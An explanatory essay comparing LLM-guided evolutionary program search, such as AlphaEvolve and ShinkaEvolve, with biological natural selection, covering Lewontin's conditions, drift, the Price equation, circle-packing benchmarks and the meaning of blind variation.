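# Evolutionary search by AI systems compared with natural selection

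## Natural selection and what it requires

In evolutionary search, a computer program makes many variants of a candidate solution, scores them, makes new variants from the better ones, and repeats the process. AI systems now use this method to look for better computer programs, mathematical proofs and other AI systems. Much of its vocabulary comes from biology, including "population", "mutation", "generation" and "fitness".

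If an AI system that breeds and culls programs like this is carrying out evolution in the biologist's sense, perhaps some of what biologists know about evolution carries over, including less welcome findings such as the tendency of evolved creatures to look after themselves first. Otherwise, those conclusions need some other support. The process does count as evolution by the definition that biologists and philosophers most often quote, but that definition is so undemanding that meeting it settles much less than one might think.

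A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and code, and it can write and edit both. An agent is a language model together with the code, tools and memory that let it act over many steps, for instance by editing a file, running it, reading the error message and trying again. An evolutionary algorithm carries out an evolutionary search. Such algorithms are decades older than language models, and engineers have used them to control robots, repair software and design machines. Miikkulainen and Forrest, in *A biological perspective on evolutionary computation* (2021), describe the procedure as repeated mutation, recombination (mixing parts of two parents) and selection in a population of digital individuals. The mutations were traditionally random changes, but in newer systems a language model often writes them.

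### Three conditions

The usual definition comes from Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. Richard Lewontin, an evolutionary geneticist, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and their offspring tend to be alike in how much they contribute to later generations.

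As long as all three hold, Lewontin argued, the population will change. Fitness here means expected success in leaving descendants.

The heredity condition is slightly wrong as stated, because it requires fitness to be inherited when only the trait has to be. Godfrey-Smith (2007) explains why in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Suppose tall individuals have more children than short ones and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many children anyone has. Lewontin's later versions require only that offspring resemble their parents. With that correction, natural selection is the change in a population that results when its members differ, the differences affect how many descendants they leave, and the descendants inherit the differences.

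None of this requires genes, or even living things. Lewontin's own examples include single molecules. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put one RNA molecule into a mixture of RNA's building blocks and a copying enzyme. The enzyme made copies, with occasional mistakes, and some of the mistaken copies replicated faster than the original. When the mixture contained a chemical that slows RNA synthesis, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Scarcity isn't necessary either. Natural selection also occurs when two strains of bacteria multiply in more broth than they could use and one divides faster.

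Lewontin's conditions also leave open where the variation comes from and who or what does the selecting. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, argues that the conditions hold for AI even if intelligent designers set every criterion of selection, and even if a guided search supplies the variants instead of random mutation. Godfrey-Smith takes the same view. A few formulations require random variation, including one that Lewontin co-wrote with Joseph Fracchia in a 1999 essay on whether culture evolves. Godfrey-Smith leaves this requirement out, which seems right, since good variants spread through a population in the same way wherever they came from. He concedes that selection may explain less of the result when the variation is already biased in a useful direction. He also sees no theoretical importance, within biology, in the distinction between natural and artificial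 selection, since peahens choosing mates and pigeon fanciers choosing pigeons are both selecting.

An evolutionary search over programs therefore qualifies as natural selection. The programs differ, the higher-scoring ones get more copies, and the copies resemble the programs they came from. People sometimes overlook the need for reproduction. A system that writes a thousand programs, keeps the best one and discards the rest has only culled them. Godfrey-Smith treats culling as part of natural selection but not sufficient for it, because no program has descended from another. The search becomes evolutionary when it makes new programs from the survivors.

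### Selection and luck

Populations also change by chance, which biologists call random genetic drift. Lightning may kill the fitter of two animals, or a storm may carry three ordinary finches to an empty island. Drift and selection both affect which individuals become parents, and Millstein (2007), in *7 Things You Should Believe About Drift and Selection*, distinguishes them by cause. In selection, heritable physical differences between individuals help cause the differences in their reproductive success, whereas in drift those physical differences are causally irrelevant. Philosophers still disagree about exactly what drift is (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Genetic Drift*), but the causal test is adequate for most purposes.

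Suppose four programs score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some task, with a mean of 2.5. A faulty search ignores the scores, draws two of the programs at random and copies each of them twice. One of the six possible pairs is the two best programs, so one time in six the mean rises to 3.5, as it would if the search had selected by score. An observer who saw only the scores before and after could not tell which kind of search had run. But the scores did not affect which programs were copied, and over many repetitions the rises and falls in the mean cancel out.

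The geneticist George Price, whose equation comes up below, made the same point in *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), written around 1971 and published after his death. He argued that random selection is not selection, and that anyone who paid for "Selected Eggs" would object on learning that they had been picked at random. He also insisted that either a natural force or an intelligent agent with preferences can do the selecting, and he wanted a definition of the process that left psychology out.

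A search can reliably increase a trait that nobody scored, and the causal test also covers this case. Suppose the two best programs happen to contain long comments, which do nothing when the program runs. Copying those two raises the average comment length along with the score. Godfrey-Smith would say that the score evolved by natural selection and the comment length merely came along with it. Price's example is a prospector who picks out rocks by the gold he can see and brings home the silver mixed in with it.

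Drift matters far more in biology than in computing. Selection in natural populations is often weak, so neutral and even slightly harmful mutations persist, and some later become the starting point for a large improvement. Most evolutionary algorithms, as Miikkulainen and Forrest describe them, use small populations and much stronger selection than is found in nature. Neutral and mildly harmful changes disappear almost at once. For the sake of speed, engineers accept that the population tends to settle quickly on a local optimum, a solution that is better than similar ones but may be well short of the best.

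### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions tell us whether to expect change. They don't tell us how much of a given change to credit to selection. For that there is an equation by George Price, who had been a chemist and a science journalist before he took up evolutionary theory in London. He first published the approach in Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*. In its common form it reads:

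Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is any measurable trait, such as height or a program's score, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. An individual leaves w descendants, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and E stands for an average over all parents.

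Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Let q be the share of the parent population that belongs to a given type, and q′ the share of the next generation that descends from that type. Then q′ = qw/w̄, which is just what it means for w to count descendants. If z′ is the average trait among a type's descendants, the new population mean is Σq′z′ and the old one is Σqz. Subtract, then add and take away Σq′z in the middle, and the difference splits into two sums:

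Δz̄ = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z)

The sum on the left measures the effect of the shift in shares, with every type's trait held fixed. It equals Cov(w,z)/w̄, the selection term. The sum on the right measures the effect of offspring differing from their parents, with the new shares held fixed. It equals E(wΔz)/w̄, the transmission term, and covers all change that isn't due to selection, including mutation, copying errors, learning and deliberate editing.

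If the search works properly on the four programs, it makes two copies of each of the top two and discards the originals.

| Program | Score z | Copies w | w × z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, or 3.5 − (1 × 2.5) = 1.0. Since w̄ is 1, the selection term is +1.0. If the copies are exact, the transmission term is zero and the mean score rises from 2.5 to 3.5.

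The search usually then edits the copies, because otherwise it would never find anything new. Most random changes to a working program do harm, so suppose the edits lower the copies' scores by 0.2 on average. The transmission term is then −0.2, and the mean ends at 3.3. If a capable editor makes changes that raise the scores by 0.5 on average, the mean ends at 4.0. Editing then accounts for a third of the total gain of 1.5, and selection accounts for the rest.

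(One trap in the vocabulary: engineers call the score the fitness, while in the equation fitness is w, the number of copies. In an evolutionary search the two go together because somebody wrote a rule that connects them.)

The transmission term accounts for heredity, which is easiest to see by removing heredity from the example. Suppose the copies of C and D were programs unrelated to their parents, scoring 2.5 on average. C's offspring would then average 0.5 less than C, and D's would average 1.5 less than D, so the transmission term would be −1.0. This would exactly cancel the selection term, and the mean would stay at 2.5.

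The same cancellation can happen with heredity intact. Godfrey-Smith takes an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which a population varies in wealth, the rich have more children, and the children of the rich tend to be rich. All of Lewontin's conditions hold. But children also tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents, and in Brandon's numbers this exactly offsets the advantage of the rich, so the next generation looks just like the last. Lewontin's conditions therefore guarantee change only if nothing in transmission counteracts selection, and something often does. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, treats improvement by selection and decay in transmission as opposing forces that can balance.

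In genetics, researchers can mostly ignore the transmission term. DNA is copied faithfully, and mutations arise regardless of whether they would help, so the term averages out to about zero and a steady trend in one direction is good evidence of selection. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) shows that this inference can fail badly outside genetics. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the previous generation, and tracked how complicated the songs were. In the first run, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but occasionally forgot a detail and replaced it with something more obvious. In the third, learners preferred singers with complicated songs but forgot too much for that preference to make up for. Songs got simpler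 in every run and the three curves look almost identical, even though selection explains the trend in the first run, plays no part in the second and works against the trend in the third.

Evolutionary search with a language model resembles copying by Nettle's singers more than the copying of DNA. The model doesn't edit at random, so its edits can raise or lower the average score even without selection. A rising curve of scores therefore doesn't prove that selection caused the improvement. Checking this requires looking at how copies differ from their parents.

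A positive covariance does not prove selection either. In the lucky draw described earlier, the search ignored the scores and happened to pick C and D, and the covariance was also 1.0. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, removes chance effects by defining w as the expected number of offspring rather than the actual number. In the random draw, every program has the same expected number of copies, one, so the covariance drops to zero. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, has proposed a similar split that counts the difference between actual and expected offspring as drift. Godfrey-Smith doubts that this fully works, because accident can produce exactly the expected number of offspring, so a match between the two does not show how the number came about. He falls back on the causal question of whether the trait made a difference to reproduction. This is easy to check for programs,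 since one can read the code that picks the parents, but not for organisms.

Some biologists think the whole equation is empty. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield call it the equivalent of a tautology, and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one goal more than the opponent. Frank and Gardner accept that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself. It divides up the change in a generation that has already happened. If the four programs are run again with exact copying, the second round adds only 0.5, because the survivors now score 3, 3, 4 and 4. The third round adds nothing, because they all score 4 by then. The equation describes each round correctly, but predicting the later rounds from the first also requires knowing how the copying works. Gardner replies that a child learning football does need to hear that the aim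 is to score more goals. The equation is useful as a definition of selection that holds for anything with parents and offspring.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the Price equation to derive a general formula that also covers gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Gradient descent has no population; it repeatedly adjusts a single set of numbers in the direction that improves performance. Frank includes it by shrinking the spread of a population towards a point, where slopes and curvatures replace the covariances in the formula. Because the mathematics also fits a process with no births or deaths, a good fit gives little reason to expect lifelike results.

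### More and less Darwinian

The minimal definition covers a wide range of cases. In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree instead of tightening the definition until only the proper cases remain. He imagines a space with several dimensions in which each evolving population has a position. Clear cases, such as animals and plants evolving in the wild, sit together in one corner. Doubtful cases lie further out, and their positions show how far they are from the clear cases and in which direction.

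Fidelity of copying is one of the dimensions. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of the book of the same name, the philosopher Daniel Dennett explains that when fidelity is too low, mistakes destroy adaptations faster than they can accumulate. Plants and animals copy DNA far more accurately than that, with roughly one mutation or fewer per ten billion letters. Computers copy files even more reliably, so in a search over programs nearly all the infidelity comes from the editing step, and designers can choose how much to allow.

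The smoothness of the fitness landscape also matters. The landscape is a map on which each possible design is a point and its fitness is the height of the ground there. A population can climb smooth ground by small steps, but on jagged ground it gets stuck because every small step leads down. Program code is less jagged than one might expect, given that a single wrong character can stop a program from running. Miikkulainen and Forrest report that as many as 30 to 40 per cent of random mutations to source code make no difference to the behaviour under test.

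Success can also depend more or less on an individual's intrinsic traits, rather than its luck or location. When this dependence is weak, the result is drift. In evolutionary search, the dependence is strong because the same evaluator, the program that runs and scores the candidates, usually tests all of them under the same conditions. If the test is noisy, success depends partly on luck again.

Another factor is reproductive specialization. In animals, only the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, contributes to the next generation. A liver cell may divide many times, but its line ends with the body because of its position in the body, not because of any defect. Godfrey-Smith calls this de-Darwinizing. When single cells first joined into bodies, most of them largely stopped competing in their own right (in cancer, they start again). Searches over programs are loosely similar.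 The text of a program passes to the next round, but only the score is kept from what the program did when it ran. The analogy is strained, though, because the search copies the text, rather than the text copying itself.

Many things are Darwinian in some of these respects but not in others. Slime molds evolve without a clear division between germ line and body. Empires grow and compete but don't have offspring in any clear sense. Most computer viruses copy themselves very well but hardly vary.

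Dennett admires this scheme but thinks it needs more dimensions. In later work on culture, he adds several about minds: whether design comes from the top down or from the bottom up, whether the search for new variants is directed or random, and how much anyone involved understands. Examples range from habits and catchy tunes that people pass on without thinking to traditions that they revise on purpose. Boudry and Friederich think direction by intelligent agents is the most important way the evolution of AI systems is likely to differ from the standard biological case. Engineers partly understand what they are building, so they can predict which changes will help and make large ones in a single step. Aircraft developed this way, partly by trial and error and partly from knowledge of aerodynamics.

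An evolutionary process can be guided in its variation, its selection, or both. In a traditional evolutionary algorithm, variation is blind, meaning that a change is no more likely to arise because it would help, but people guide selection by deciding what counts as a good score. When a language model makes the edits, variation is guided too. Boudry and Friederich think guided selection matters more than guided variation, because an intelligent selector decides what the population gets better at even when the variants are random. Dog breeders, for example, worked with whatever mutations arose and still produced both lapdogs and fighting dogs.

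This is in some tension with Godfrey-Smith's remark that the line between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance, but most of the tension can be resolved. Who does the selecting doesn't affect whether selection is happening, but it can determine which traits spread, and the dispute over whether AI systems would evolve to be selfish is largely about which traits would spread. Lewontin's conditions are the same for a wolf pack and a kennel, so they can't be used to predict which of the two will produce an animal that fetches.

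## How an AI system runs an evolutionary search

Using a language model to evolve programs works only for some tasks. *EvoMaestro* (2026), which presents a tool for steering such searches, gives two conditions: a solution must be a program that a computer can run, and a computer must be able to score the result safely and fairly reliably.

A packing puzzle has become the usual test case. The aim is to fit 26 circles, which can differ in size, into a square with sides of length 1 without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve beat the best known packing in May 2025, and developers of later systems still use the puzzle.

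### The loop

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) summarizes its system as a six-line loop. The version below follows that loop and adds a simple rule for choosing parents.

```
archive = [start, with its score]
repeat 1000 times:
    top      = the best fifth of the archive
    parent   = random draw from top, chances in proportion to score
    examples = two other programs from the archive
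    prompt   = task + examples and their scores
                    + parent and its score + "suggest an edit"
    edit     = model(prompt)
    child    = apply(edit, parent)
    score    = evaluate(child)
    if child is valid: add child and score to archive
return the best program in the archive
```

A person supplies the starting program and the evaluator. The starting program has to run, but it can be crude. AlphaEvolve, for example, accepts one whose functions only return constants. Comments in the code mark the parts that the model may change. In *RadonBench* (2026), a set of test problems in geometry, the model may change only four functions, and the starting program produces no solutions, so it contains no human ideas about how to find one.

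Suppose the archive holds ten programs and the best two score 2.4 and 1.6. Those two are the top fifth, and the rule picks the better one with probability 2.4/4.0, or 60 per cent. The parent stays in the archive and can have more children later, whereas the four-program search in the previous section discarded its parents. In the Price equation, w would be the number of times the rule picks a program as a parent, and the model's edits would produce the transmission term.

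The prompt contains the parent program, a few other programs and all their scores. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, where the task is to improve an image classifier, the prompt contains an earlier program with an average score of 0.513, the current one with 0.624, and a request for a new idea. People often add advice. The circle-packing prompt in *Helix* (2026) includes three points: tightly packed circles tend to form hexagonal patterns, the edges of a square spoil those patterns, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.635.

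The model usually outputs a search-and-replace edit, which gives a passage to find in the parent program and the text to replace it with. In the classifier example, one edit increases the number of blocks in the neural network from three to six. If the program is short, the model can rewrite all of it instead.

Then the evaluator runs the child. For circle packing, it only has to check a few inequalities, which *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) lists. A circle with centre (x, y) and radius r lies inside the square if x and y are both between r and 1 − r. Two circles don't overlap if the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii. If the packing passes, the score is the sum of the radii. Other tasks need much more computing, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single candidate. To avoid using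 that much on poor programs, AlphaEvolve can run a cascade of tests, in which a candidate has to do well on the easy tests before it gets to those that need more computing.

Finally, the child joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Nothing in this loop changes the language model. In round 900 the model is the same as it was in round 1, and whatever the search has discovered reaches it through the prompt. (A few systems, including the one in *ThetaEvolve* (2025), also train the model during the search.)

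### Twenty-six circles

A simple packing puts 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and a 26th, of radius 0.041, in a gap between four of them, for a score of 2.541. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, derive an upper bound on the score. The circles' total area can't exceed the square's, so πΣr² ≤ 1. For a given sum of squares, the sum of the radii is largest when all the radii are equal, so n radii sum to at most √(n/π), which is 2.877 for 26 circles. The best packing known before AlphaEvolve scored 2.634.

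Asankhaya Sharma shows how a program for this task changed over one search in *OpenEvolve*, his open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve. His starting program puts one circle in the centre of the square, eight in a ring at distance 0.3 and sixteen in a ring at distance 0.7. The sides of the square are 0.5 from the centre, so most of the outer ring lands outside. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) outlines the rest of the program, which moves stray centres back inside, gives each circle a radius equal to its distance from the nearest side, and shrinks any pair that overlaps. Circles centred almost on the edge end up with almost no radius. The radii work out to a total of a little under 1, far worse than the plain grid.

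By generation 10, the program placed six circles of radius 0.1035 around a central circle of radius 0.1675. By generation 100, it arranged the circles in staggered rows instead of rings. Both versions listed or calculated the positions. The final version instead called SLSQP, a standard optimization routine from a free software library. It treated the coordinates of the 26 centres and the 26 radii as 78 unknowns, which the routine adjusted to maximize the sum of the radii without letting the circles overlap.

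The search began with programs that describe a packing and ended with a program that looks for one. AlphaEvolve's developers do this on purpose. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) calls it search mode. Each program is given the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to look for a better one. The program's score is the score of the best construction it finds. Calling a language model is slow and expensive compared with testing a packing, and in search mode one call can produce a program that tests millions of candidates.

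This makes it harder to tell how much each part contributed to a record. The language model and the selection of programs found a good method, but SLSQP did the fine positioning. Berthold and colleagues left out the evolutionary search. They wrote several packing problems as lists of constraints, gave them to two general-purpose optimization programs, and beat AlphaEvolve's results on three problems.

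| Problem | Best before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square, sum of radii (higher is better) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598, ShinkaEvolve |
| 32 circles in a square, sum of radii (higher is better) | 2.936 | 2.93794 | 2.93957, Berthold and colleagues |
| 11 unit hexagons in a hexagon, side length (lower is better) | 3.943 | 3.93010 | 3.92451, Berthold and colleagues |
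| 12 unit hexagons in a hexagon, side length (lower is better) | 4.000 | 3.94192 | 3.94165, Berthold and colleagues |

The ShinkaEvolve figure comes from Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025). Their system, built at Sakana AI, needed only about 150 candidate programs. It quickly found basic ways of setting the radii, improved more slowly as constraint-based methods appeared, and finished by restarting its best methods from different positions.

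ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve is only 0.00012. According to *ThetaEvolve*, ShinkaEvolve's evaluator allows an overlap of one ten-millionth, while AlphaEvolve's allows none. This can't explain the lead, because shrinking every radius by one ten-millionth would remove any such overlap and lower the total by only 0.0000026, about a fiftieth of the lead.

The circle-packing puzzle is now a poor test of discovery because the answer is on the internet. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes a system that evolves its web searches along with its programs. In one search for this puzzle, the system looked for a file of coordinates for a known packing so that its next program could use them directly.

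### Keeping the search diverse

The obvious strategy is hill climbing, which means editing the best program every time. When Lange and colleagues tried it on the circles, the results improved quickly at first and then stalled, because the search had reached a local optimum and had no other programs to fall back on.

The rule in the pseudocode is better, but late in the circle search the top programs all score about 2.63, so drawing them in proportion to score gives them almost equal chances. One of ShinkaEvolve's rules uses ranks instead. The program ranked r gets a chance proportional to r^(−α), where the user chooses α. With α = 0 every program has an equal chance, and with a very large α the best program is almost always chosen. With α = 1 and ten programs, the best has a 34 per cent chance and the worst 3.4 per cent, however close their scores are.

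Another of its rules also counts children. Each program gets the weight

w = σ(λ(F − F_median)) × 1/(1 + N)

where F is its score, N is the number of children it already has, and λ sets how much the score matters. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the median score. (The w here is a chance of being picked, not a number of descendants as in the Price equation.) A top program with nine children has a weight of about 0.1. A middling program with no children has a weight of 0.5, so the search is five times as likely to try it next. This rule did better than hill climbing in ShinkaEvolve's tests.

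Many systems also divide the population into islands, subpopulations that breed separately and occasionally exchange members. If the programs on one island all come to arrange circles in rings, those on another can still arrange them in rows. ShinkaEvolve starts every island from the same program and lets some members migrate. It never moves an island's best program, so that the islands don't all converge on one design.

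MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, protects variety differently, by comparing each program only with others of its kind. The designer picks features that describe a program, such as its length and code complexity (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026), and makes a grid out of them. Each cell keeps only its best program. A short program that scores 2.50 can therefore survive when a long one scores 2.63, because they are in different cells. AlphaEvolve's archive combines ideas from MAP-Elites and islands. In OpenEvolve, the user can also let a new program replace the current one in a cell when their scores are tied (OpenEvolve's documentation includes the code). Neutral changes can then accumulate, as they do under genetic drift in nature.

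Language models often suggest nearly the same program twice, and testing it again wastes time. ShinkaEvolve converts each program into a list of numbers that represents its content and compares that list with those of existing programs. If the similarity to an existing program is above 0.95, a second language model judges whether the new one is really different. Lange and colleagues found that the numerical check helped a lot and the second model's check helped only slightly.

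Using several models also adds variety. Google DeepMind (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as using a fast model to try many ideas and a stronger one for occasional deeper suggestions. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included cheap models. They suspect that the cheap models' suggestions, though worse on average, were more varied.

All of this can run in parallel. AlphaEvolve starts new edits while earlier candidates are still running, instead of waiting for a whole generation to finish. Georgiev and colleagues tried between 2 and 20 parallel threads on one problem in mathematical analysis. With more threads, the search beat the published record sooner but needed more calls to the model in total.

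### From bit strings to AlphaEvolve

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, developed genetic algorithms in the 1960s and described them in a 1975 book. His candidates were strings of symbols, typically zeros and ones, and the algorithm flipped symbols at random and spliced pairs of strings together. John Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* applied the idea to computer programs. According to Novikov and colleagues, the drawback was that people had to write by hand the rules for changing a program, and such rules are hard to design and can miss important features of the problem.

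In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues had a language model make the changes instead, and used the method to write programs that control simulated robots. In late 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch evolved short Python functions and found new results on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. It also found better rules for packing items into bins.

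FunSearch evolved a single function of up to about 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from a small model. AlphaEvolve can evolve a file of hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of suggestions. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) treats the amount of code being evolved as the main difference between the early systems and the recent ones, which can change both a function and the larger algorithm around it.

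### What AlphaEvolve achieved

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is in matrix multiplication. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that, applied twice, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices using 49 multiplications of individual numbers. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. People already knew methods with fewer than 49, but those don't work recursively, so they can't speed up the multiplication of larger matrices. The program that found the new method evolved through 15 successive mutations. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve beat the best known method for 14, matched it for 38 and fell short for 2.

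Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Many of the improvements were tiny. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 spheres in 11 dimensions to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, where the previous record was 592.

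Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing systems. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It also found a program that sped up a key operation in training Gemini, Google's language model, by 23 per cent on average and cut total training time by 1 per cent. Gemini models had suggested the edits, so AlphaEvolve slightly sped up the training of the models it depends on.

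Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, then tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported the failures as well. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They found it good at getting results that required only the right combination of standard ideas, which nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

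Hints from people made a large difference. One problem concerned Nikodym sets in a finite plane of q² points. In a Nikodym set, every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without help, AlphaEvolve left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, which is far more when q is large, but didn't tell it how. With this hint, it soon found sets that came close and eventually reached that number.

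Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, though newcomers may need longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

### Newer systems

In December 2025, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria announced AlphaEvolve's release to Google's cloud customers in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, and Tamulevičius announced its general availability the following year. Open-source systems have largely caught up with AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 problems. In September 2026, *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* set ten new records for packing between 101 and 114 circles, at a total cost of $28.

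ShinkaEvolve was also tested outside its developers' control. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2026), in an award entry also called *ShinkaEvolve*, report that a team used it during a 72-hour international programming contest in 2025. After 320 trials costing about $60, the team's program could solve large mazes in 13 seconds instead of 127. The team won, but its members had written the program that ShinkaEvolve sped up.

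Other designs evolve something besides a program. GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, evolves the written instructions that an AI system follows. A language model reads a record of what went wrong and rewrites the instructions. GEPA chooses parents from the candidates that do best on at least one training example, so a candidate that does well on only a few examples can survive despite a poor average score. EvoX, from early 2026, evolves the search strategy along with the solutions, so the way it chooses and changes parents can improve during a run.

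In some of the latest systems, the model does more than suggest an edit. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) replaces the single model call with persistent agents that design and run their own experiments. Researchers are also developing better evaluators, including outside evolutionary search. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) combine teams of agents with software that checks mathematically whether an algorithm is correct.

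### The parts and their counterparts in biology

| Part of the search | Counterpart in biology | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a program | Genome | The model reads the text and its score before changing it. Nothing reads a genome this way before it mutates. |
| What the program does when it runs | Body and behaviour of an organism | The program doesn't have to stay alive or reproduce. The search copies it. |
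| The model's edit | Mutation | The model is trying to improve the program, and one edit can make several changes that depend on each other. |
| Several programs in one prompt | Sexual reproduction | The model can borrow an idea without copying any code, and from any number of programs. |
| Evaluator's score | Fitness | The score comes first and then decides who reproduces. Biological fitness is expected success in reproducing. |
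| Rule for choosing parents | Differences in reproductive success | A person writes the rule and can replace it. |
| Archive | Population | Programs don't age. One from round 1 can become a parent in round 900, like a seed that sprouts after centuries. |
| Islands | Partly isolated populations | All the islands usually have the same evaluator, whereas real islands differ in climate, food and predators. |
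| Cell in a MAP-Elites grid | Ecological niche | The designer draws the cells in advance. Organisms partly create niches for themselves and for each other. |
| Rejection of near-duplicates | None that is close | Rare types sometimes have an advantage in nature, but nothing stops a bacterium from producing an identical copy. |

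## Variation: random mutation, computed steps and a model's proposals

In an evolutionary search such as AlphaEvolve's, a language model produces the new variants, whereas in biology they come from copying errors and chemical damage to DNA. Biologists call this biological variation random, or blind, but they don't use either word in quite its ordinary sense.

### What "blind" means

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thinking consists of producing ideas without knowing which will work and keeping the ones that do, which he called blind variation and selective retention. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, quotes two of Campbell's conditions for blindness. Variations must arise independently of current environmental conditions, and trials must be uncorrelated with the solution, so that a correct trial is no more likely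 than an incorrect one. Campbell's paper adds a third condition, that a later trial must not use the direction of an earlier trial's error to correct it.

Read literally, the condition about correct and incorrect trials is stricter than the one biologists use. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, points out that mutations are far from equally likely. Some regions of a genome mutate more often than others, ultraviolet light and certain chemicals raise the rate, and a change in one direction can be more common than the reverse. For the biologist Douglas Futuyma, whom Kronfeldner cites, mutation is random in the sense that its chance of occurring doesn't depend on whether the organism is in an environment where it would help. Mutation can therefore be biased and still blind, as long as the bias isn't towards changes that would help.

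The philosopher Elliott Sober defines directed mutation more exactly. Suppose a gene comes in two forms, A and a. Let u be the probability that A mutates into a, and v the probability of the reverse. Mutation is directed if u is greater than v because a is the fitter form. If u is greater for some chemical reason, mutation is undirected even when a happens to be fitter.

Campbell later used "blind" more loosely, for any case where nobody knows in advance whether an idea is worthwhile. In that sense nearly all research is blind, and so is every edit from a language model, because nobody knows whether the edit improves the program until the evaluator runs it. Kronfeldner prefers the biologists' sense, because people who argue that thought resembles evolution shouldn't redefine evolution's terms to do so. On that definition, variation is either blind or guided to some degree, and selection is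 unnecessary only if every variant is the right one.

Simonton thinks blindness comes in degrees. His measure of how "sighted" an idea is multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1: how likely the idea was to come up, how useful it was, and how much its author knew beforehand about its usefulness. A working idea that had a 50 per cent chance of coming up, from someone with a fairly weak hunch that it would work (0.4), gets 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2. A lucky guess gets zero because its author had no prior knowledge that it would work. He argues that highly creative ideas can't be highly sighted, because a creative idea has to be improbable and surprising. This follows from his definitions, so it isn't evidence about how people think. But it suggests a drawback of good guidance, since a process that proposes ideas only when there is reason to expect them to work will rarely propose anything surprising.

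### How biologists tested it

Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published the classic test in 1943. When a virus infects a dish of the bacterium *E. coli*, it kills almost all the cells, but a few survive and have resistant descendants. Contact with the virus might make those few cells resistant, or they might have mutated before it arrived. The two explanations can predict the same average number of survivors but different amounts of variation in that number.

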